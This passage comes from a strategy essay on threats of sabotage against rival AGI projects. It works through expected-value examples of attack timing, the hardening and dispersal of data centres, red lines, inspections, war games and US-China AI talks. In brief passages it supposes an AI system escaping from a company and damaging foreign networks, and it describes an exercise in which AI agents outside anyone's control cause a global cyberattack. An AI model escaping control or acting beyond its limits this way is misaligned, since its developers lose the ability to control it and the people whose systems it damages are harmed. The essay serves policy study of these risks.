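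Such drills would also have a practical benefit. Holmes warns that a weapon kept so secret that nobody practises with it may perform badly, or not at all, when needed, and the same must be true of a recovery plan. Secrecy can also keep a government's own officials from using what they have. Green and Long report that players in classified American war games often lack clearance for secret programmes and have to trust that these will work, which one participant compared to "magic pixie dust". A diplomat who does not know about the backup sites cannot use them to persuade a rival that an attack would fail.

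Inspections could provide better proof, but they would also reveal more. Vaynman and Volpe explain this with a second property, integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish by purpose but has few uses, so inspectors can visit a reactor without learning much about the rest of a country's military. AI is also hard to distinguish, but it is spreading everywhere. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would expose too many other secrets.

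Inspections to check limits on weapons can reveal targets, and an inspection to confirm that a builder had three working sites would have the same problem. The inspector would have to show that each site held enough chips, had its own power supply and could take over the project. Those findings would also give a threatener an excellent target list.

### Riding out an attack

In nuclear strategy, a force that can ride out an attack can still function afterwards. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), applies this idea to AI. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the military uses that adversaries find for AI. Greater resilience would make American AI projects harder to disrupt, and the countermeasures would reduce what the United States had to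 fear if a rival moved ahead.

Frelinger and Mueller intend AGI Rideout to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, and to keep as many options as possible for later. They don't intend it to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy therefore depends less on forecasts than MAIM, which requires threateners to recognise a dangerous project in time. AGI Rideout resembles the part of Mazarr's strategy that relies on resilience.

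Surviving an attack is harder for an AI project than for a nuclear force. A state can retaliate with a few surviving submarines, but a few surviving chips may not be enough to finish the project. The state therefore has to preserve a much larger share of the project's resources or be able to replace them quickly.

Hardening also needs the cooperation of companies. Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, thinks that the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively, but that firms may resist sacrificing efficiency for protection they do not think they need. He recommends having teams play the attacker in earnest, since the most serious vulnerabilities may not be obvious. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) gives the government a reason to pay for some of this protection. American agencies increasingly rely on AI, so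 interruptions at data centres could spread to other vital systems.

### Secure against thieves but open to sabotage

MAIM can work only if rival states can still reach each other's AI projects, so its supporters can't want those projects to be too secure. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security would have to be strong enough to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival states to see one another's progress and sabotage it. They leave open whether AI projects will have this level of security.

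Suppose, using invented figures, that a threatener still has a threshold of 0.42 and that a chance of theft by criminals above 0.05 is unacceptable. Under weak security, criminals succeed with probability 0.40 and a rival state's sabotage succeeds with probability 0.80. Better security lowers these to 0.04 and 0.50, so the risk of theft is acceptable and sabotage remains above the threshold. A further improvement lowers them to 0.01 and 0.30, which puts sabotage below the threshold and makes the threat empty. A builder that wanted to keep its project would have good reason to make that further improvement.

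AI hacking tools could make the balance harder to find. If criminals can download models nearly as good as those intelligence services use, any defence that keeps out criminals will also keep out most spies. States could still use insiders or missiles, or tamper with supplies years in advance.

A rival could sabotage an AI project by attacking exposed power lines rather than hacking in, which makes it easier to protect the project against theft while leaving it open to sabotage. But the rival would still need to know how far the project had come, and strong protection against theft would hide much of that.

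Barnett and Scher think the visibility of AI projects and the potential for sabotage are probably both high at present, because training the leading models takes many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that this could change and that both are hard to predict. A secret software advance that cut the number of chips needed to a tenth would reduce both, and the state making the threat might not know it had happened.

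## Does doubt about success prevent attacks or bring them forward?

A government that doubts its attack would work may leave the builder alone. It may instead attack sooner, before its chances get worse, or on a larger scale to improve them. Its choice depends largely on how it expects the chance of success, s, to change if it waits.

Doubt that an attack would succeed today deters a threatener from attacking. Let B, the value of stopping the project, be 100 again, with K, the loss from attacking, at 30 and F, the extra loss from failing, at 20. Attacking is worthwhile only if s, the chance of success, is above 0.42, so a threatener that puts s at 0.3 expects to lose 14 by attacking and does nothing. Leaders who think s is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 also expect to lose 14, so they don't attack either. But they have a reason to learn more, since they would expect to gain 10 by attacking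 if they found that s was 0.5.

### The closing window

Waiting is less attractive if an attack is becoming less likely to succeed. Suppose a rival's AI project occupies a single site and s, the chance that sabotage succeeds, is 0.72. The builder has begun work on two more sites, each able to finish the project alone, which will cut s to 0.37 in a year. The threatener does not yet know whether the project is dangerous. Let r be the chance that it is, and suppose the threatener could find out by waiting a year and still have time to act. Stopping a dangerous project is worth 100 and stopping a harmless one is worth nothing, but the threatener bears the consequences of the attack, and of any failure, whether or not the project is dangerous.

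By attacking now, the threatener can expect to gain

(0.72 × 100r) − (0.28 × 20) − 30 = 72r − 35.6

If s were going to stay at 0.72, it could instead wait, attack only if the project proved dangerous, and expect to gain

r × (72 − 35.6) = 36.4r

Waiting is better by 35.6 × (1 − r), so the threatener should wait unless it is already certain that the project is dangerous.

The new sites remove that option, because with s at 0.37, an attack next year would lose 5.6 on average even against a dangerous project. A threatener that waits will therefore never attack and will gain nothing. Attacking now is better than never attacking if r is above about 0.49 (35.6 ÷ 72).

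If r is 0.6, an immediate attack has an expected gain of 7.6. The table compares this with the expected gain from waiting, for different beliefs about next year.

| What the threatener expects s to be next year | Expected gain from waiting if r is 0.6 | Attacking now is better if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 (still one site) | 21.8 | No value of r |
| 0.52 (two sites) | 7.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.37 (three sites) | 0 | 0.49 |
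| Even chance of 0.72 or 0.37 | 10.9 | 0.66 |

In the third row, the builder's precautions would have prevented an attack next year, so the threatener attacks this year, despite a 40 per cent chance that the target is harmless. It would much rather have waited, but it expects to lose the chance.

For this to happen, the threatener must know about the new sites. If the builder hides them well, the threatener sees no reason to hurry and may still attack next year, wrongly believing that s is 0.72.

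Israel's government gave a reason of this kind for bombing the Osirak reactor in 1981. It said the reactor would soon be running, and that an attack after that would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. In that case, Israel had limited time to attack because K was about to rise. The same could happen with an AI project if hospitals and banks were about to move their work into its data centre.

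Governments do not always attack when they fear a target will soon be out of reach. In 2012 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran was about to enter a "zone of immunity" by moving centrifuges into the mountain at Fordow. Israel held back for another thirteen years, and American aircraft eventually bombed Fordow. An attack had remained possible for longer than Barak suggested, partly because the United States had heavier bombs than Israel.

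### Reliable weapons and mistaken attacks

A better weapon makes a mistaken attack more likely. If s were 0.9 today instead of 0.72, the lowest r that would justify attacking before the window closed would drop from 0.49 to 0.36 (32 ÷ 90). The threatener would attack on weaker evidence, and nearly two out of three attacks made at r = 0.36 would hit a harmless project.

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro reached a similar result in *Known Unknowns* (2014), a mathematical study of why states attack others they suspect of arming. If a state's arms programme would be visible, the threat of attack deters the state from arming and there is no war. If the programme can stay hidden, a rival may attack without conclusive evidence, for fear of discovering the weapons too late. The more effective the attack would be, the more often the rival attacks a state that was not arming.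 Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Doubt about success gives harmless projects some protection, because a threatener that is unsure its weapons will work needs better evidence before using them. This is awkward for supporters of MAIM, who want threateners to have effective means of attack, because those means would also make it easier to attack a harmless project by mistake.

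### A bigger attack instead of an earlier one

A threatener can also respond to poor odds by attacking more targets. Since B and F add up to 120, each extra 0.1 of s improves its expected result by 12. If a limited attack has an s of 0.3 and an expected loss of 14, a larger one with an s of 0.7 and a K of 45 has an expected gain of 19. Leaders who reject a small attack because it would probably fail may therefore approve a large one.

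They would not do so if K rose above 64, which it easily could against a nuclear-armed builder. The temptation is greater with cyberattacks, because adding targets may have few consequences for the attacker until somebody traces the attack.

If no attack of any size has good odds of success, the threatener may threaten punishment instead, such as wrecking the builder's power grid. But once the builder has ignored the warning, the threatener would incur K by wrecking the grid and still not stop the project. The threatener's leaders would gain little from carrying out the threat, except a reputation for keeping their word.

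### Which state would attack?

Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to start a war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a monopoly. They assume rapid progress towards AGI, set out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war (a war started to stop a rival from gaining power), and apply them to three scenarios. A revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers preventive military action more broadly and reaches the same conclusion.

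The closing-window case suggests one reason they could be right. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works, so it would put r close to 1 for a rival about to catch up. Its AGI might also help it plan the attack and fend off retaliation, which would raise s and lower K. A state that is behind has none of these advantages.

This complicates MAIM, whose supporters mostly imagine a laggard threatening to sabotage the leader's project. If the leader has more reason to attack, a laggard that hardens its own project may be protecting itself from a rival about to dominate it.

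### Should AI projects stay vulnerable?

Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States and China to leave their large data centres exposed to attack, on the model of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The 1972 treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend two areas each, with up to 100 interceptor missiles per area. They cut this to one area each in 1974. A country with a nationwide shield might have been tempted to strike first, trusting the shield to stop whatever missiles its enemy had left.

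The closing-window case offers some support for leaving data centres exposed. Suppose the project is worth 100 to the builder and costs 10, and r is again 0.6. If the builder stays at one site, the threatener waits and attacks only if the project proves dangerous. The chance of losing the project is 0.6 × 0.72, or about 43 per cent, and the builder expects to gain 47. If the builder visibly starts to disperse the project, the threatener attacks at once, the chance of loss rises to 72 per cent, and the builder's expected gain falls to 18. In this case both sides are better off if the builder stays vulnerable.

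Mazarr objects that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. Peace depended on neither side being able to destroy enough of the other's weapons to prevent retaliation. The treaty kept the surviving weapons effective, so striking first was pointless. An exposed data centre, by contrast, makes striking first more likely to work. He is right about the analogy, but the case for keeping projects vulnerable can be made without it, since a state has less reason to rush an attack on a project that stays exposed.

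That advantage disappears if waiting does not give the threatener enough warning. In the example, a year's delay always reveals a dangerous project in time. If it did so only sometimes, waiting would still be better at r = 0.6 if the chance of timely warning was above about 35 per cent (7.6 ÷ 21.8). Below that, the threatener would attack now even if the builder had no plans to disperse.

Much of the dispute about stability is about this chance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years of warning. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and they see no obvious threshold for an attack. They expect each side to watch the other with near-paranoia, and Mazarr repeats their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

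A treaty would also have to last. The ABM Treaty let either party leave on six months' notice, and the United States left in 2002. If one party gave notice that it was leaving a similar treaty on data centres, the other would know it had six months left to attack. The ABM Treaty also banned deliberate concealment from the satellites that each side used to check compliance. Each side could use satellites to count radars and missile launchers, but satellite images don't show whether engineers have improved a data centre's cybersecurity.

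Hardening is weak evidence of the hostile intent that Hendrycks and Khoja infer from it. Suppose 20 per cent of builders want to dominate their rivals and 90 per cent of those harden their projects, while 60 per cent of the rest harden theirs out of fear. Seeing a builder harden its project should then raise the threatener's estimate of hostile intent only from 20 to 27 per cent. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), describes the general problem, known as the security dilemma. States that try to make themselves safer often threaten others without meaning to, especially when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

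### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Mazarr wants hardened AI projects, mutual promises not to attack them, better intelligence about Chinese AI, and enough American investment to avoid falling decisively behind. He calls this combination Resilient Equilibrium.

He is less worried about closing windows of opportunity because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and in some fields long before others. No single moment would give one country absolute dominance. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual. But he accepts that leaders who believe in a sudden breakthrough might act on that belief even if it is wrong.

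The transition to his strategy is difficult, since dispersing and hardening projects could itself end the threatener's chance to attack successfully. A promise not to attack would not fully reassure the builder, since a threatener that planned to attack could make the same promise. Timing may help more. If r is only 0.2, attacking now loses 21 on average, so the threatener does nothing even though it will soon lose the chance. A builder that disperses while its project still looks harmless is therefore much safer than one that waits until others are alarmed.

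In November 2026 President Trump said that the government would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If the government enforced this, the companies could not disperse new sites among allied countries.

The effect of protection also depends on which attacks it blocks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* that very strong cyber defences would leave rivals with only physical threats. In the earlier examples, a missile strike on a great power had a threshold of 0.83, so most threateners would give up if they could no longer use cyberattacks. But if stopping the project is worth 1,000 to a threatener because it believes its own survival is at stake, the threshold falls to about 0.10. Better cybersecurity would stop the attacks least likely to start a war, and might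 lead the most frightened governments to use missiles.

In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues instead that much of the danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are most likely to miscalculate, and that faster development could therefore make relations more stable. If each ambiguous year carried the same 5 per cent chance of a mistaken attack, the total risk would be about 40 per cent over ten years but only 14 per cent over three. However, faster development would also give governments less time to check what a rival was doing, which could raise the yearly risk.

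### What players do in war games

No state is known to have faced this choice over an AI project, so the nearest evidence comes from exercises. In the two tabletop games mentioned earlier, covert sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither. MIRI calls this a stable dynamic but does not say how many times the games were played.

In these games, doubt about success neither held the teams back nor pushed them into one decisive strike. Their behavior resembled what the political scientist Peter Schram calls "hassling", limited attacks that slow a rival's rise and can remove the need for a major preventive war. Each successful attack may delay the point at which the threatener feels it must use missiles.

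The game *Intelligence Rising* had more violent results. It typically has four teams, representing technology firms and governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers, drawing on 43 games played over four years, have seen governments that are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and have become more concerned about this over time. Disruptions to chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

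These results don't fit well with the view that a monopolist is more likely to attack. But players face no real war, and a game that lasts only a few hours may encourage dramatic moves. The games are better evidence of which plans people think of than of how often real governments would choose them.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes another exercise, run four times, that simulated a meeting of senior American officials after a global cyberattack. Establishing who was behind the attack emerged as a major need. In the second turn, set about a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the damage. The scenario did not involve sabotage of an AI project, but a builder whose data centres failed in such an attack could easily blame its rival and retaliate during that week.

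A mathematical model gives a result closer to MIRI's. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the American and Chinese race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly although both would gain from cooperating. In the model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. The possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable, and so does playing the game repeatedly, although repetition often helps cooperation by letting players punish cheats. Root finds that shared risks, such as losing control of AI, could still create conditions for cooperation.

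### Earlier and more visible red lines

A threatener would depend less on last-minute attacks if it drew its red line earlier. MIRI says a good line is one that the builder must cross to do the forbidden thing, that the threatener can monitor, and that both sides can locate. Fully automated AI research, the example Dan Hendrycks has given, is hard to monitor and comes very late. Permitted software work might be an extremely short step from a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

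MIRI would set the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Satellites can detect both, and the threatener would not have to judge how capable a model was. An earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Both countries already have large concentrations of chips, so they would have to agree on how many of them to shut down or supervise.

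An early line is easier to see, but the threat to enforce it may be harder to believe, because few governments would bomb a great power on such early evidence. An international agreement could make the threat more believable. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international halt to frontier AI, with participating countries willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

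Building such a data centre would reveal much more about a state that had signed the agreement than about one that had not, because breaking the promise suggests that the state is after something important. In the earlier example of an early missile strike, a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence put the threshold at 0.83. If the broken promise raises that chance to 60 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.16.

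### Inspection

Inspection could replace some of the guesswork about r. In the closing-window case with r at 0.6, a threatener that could learn at once whether a project was dangerous would attack only dangerous projects, and its expected gain would rise from 7.6 to 21.8. A harmless builder would avoid a 72 per cent chance of losing its project, so refusing inspection would be some evidence of danger.

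Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that a state cannot monitor until it has the inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but MIRI considers this unprecedented. Other states would have reason to resist such blackmail, and information obtained through it would be hard to trust.

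A builder can also accept inspections more easily before it disperses its project, while there is only one known site and a visit cannot reveal new targets. But it must believe that passing the inspection will keep it safe. Other governments will remember that Iran was under almost daily inspection when Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025.

### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China have begun to talk about some of these risks. They discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 and again during trade consultations in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping on 25 September, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents (The New Indian Express, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet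 by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries' leaders to take the dialogue further at their next meeting, in Shenzhen.

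That meeting, on 19 November, produced promises of closer cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, the United States had further restricted China's access to AI technology. The day after the meeting, Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

Bessent later said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. By the end of November there was no public sign that the dialogue had met separately or that the incident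 channel was operating.

A working channel between the two governments would be most useful when both wanted the truth known. If an AI system escaped from an American company and damaged Chinese networks, Washington would want Beijing to know that it was an accident. A quick warning, with technical evidence, could prevent retaliation for an attack nobody had ordered. The channel would help less when one government was running out of time to stop the other's project. A builder would call its project harmless whether or not it was, so the threatener would learn little by asking.

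Exchanging test methods could do more over time. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and rushing it, which makes it less safe. Cooperation is more stable when both believe that the risks of rushing outweigh the advantage of being first. If American and Chinese scientists ran the same tests and found the same dangers, their governments might both come to believe this. But the model doesn't include the option to attack, and the announcements so far don't include a promise to leave each other's data centres alone.
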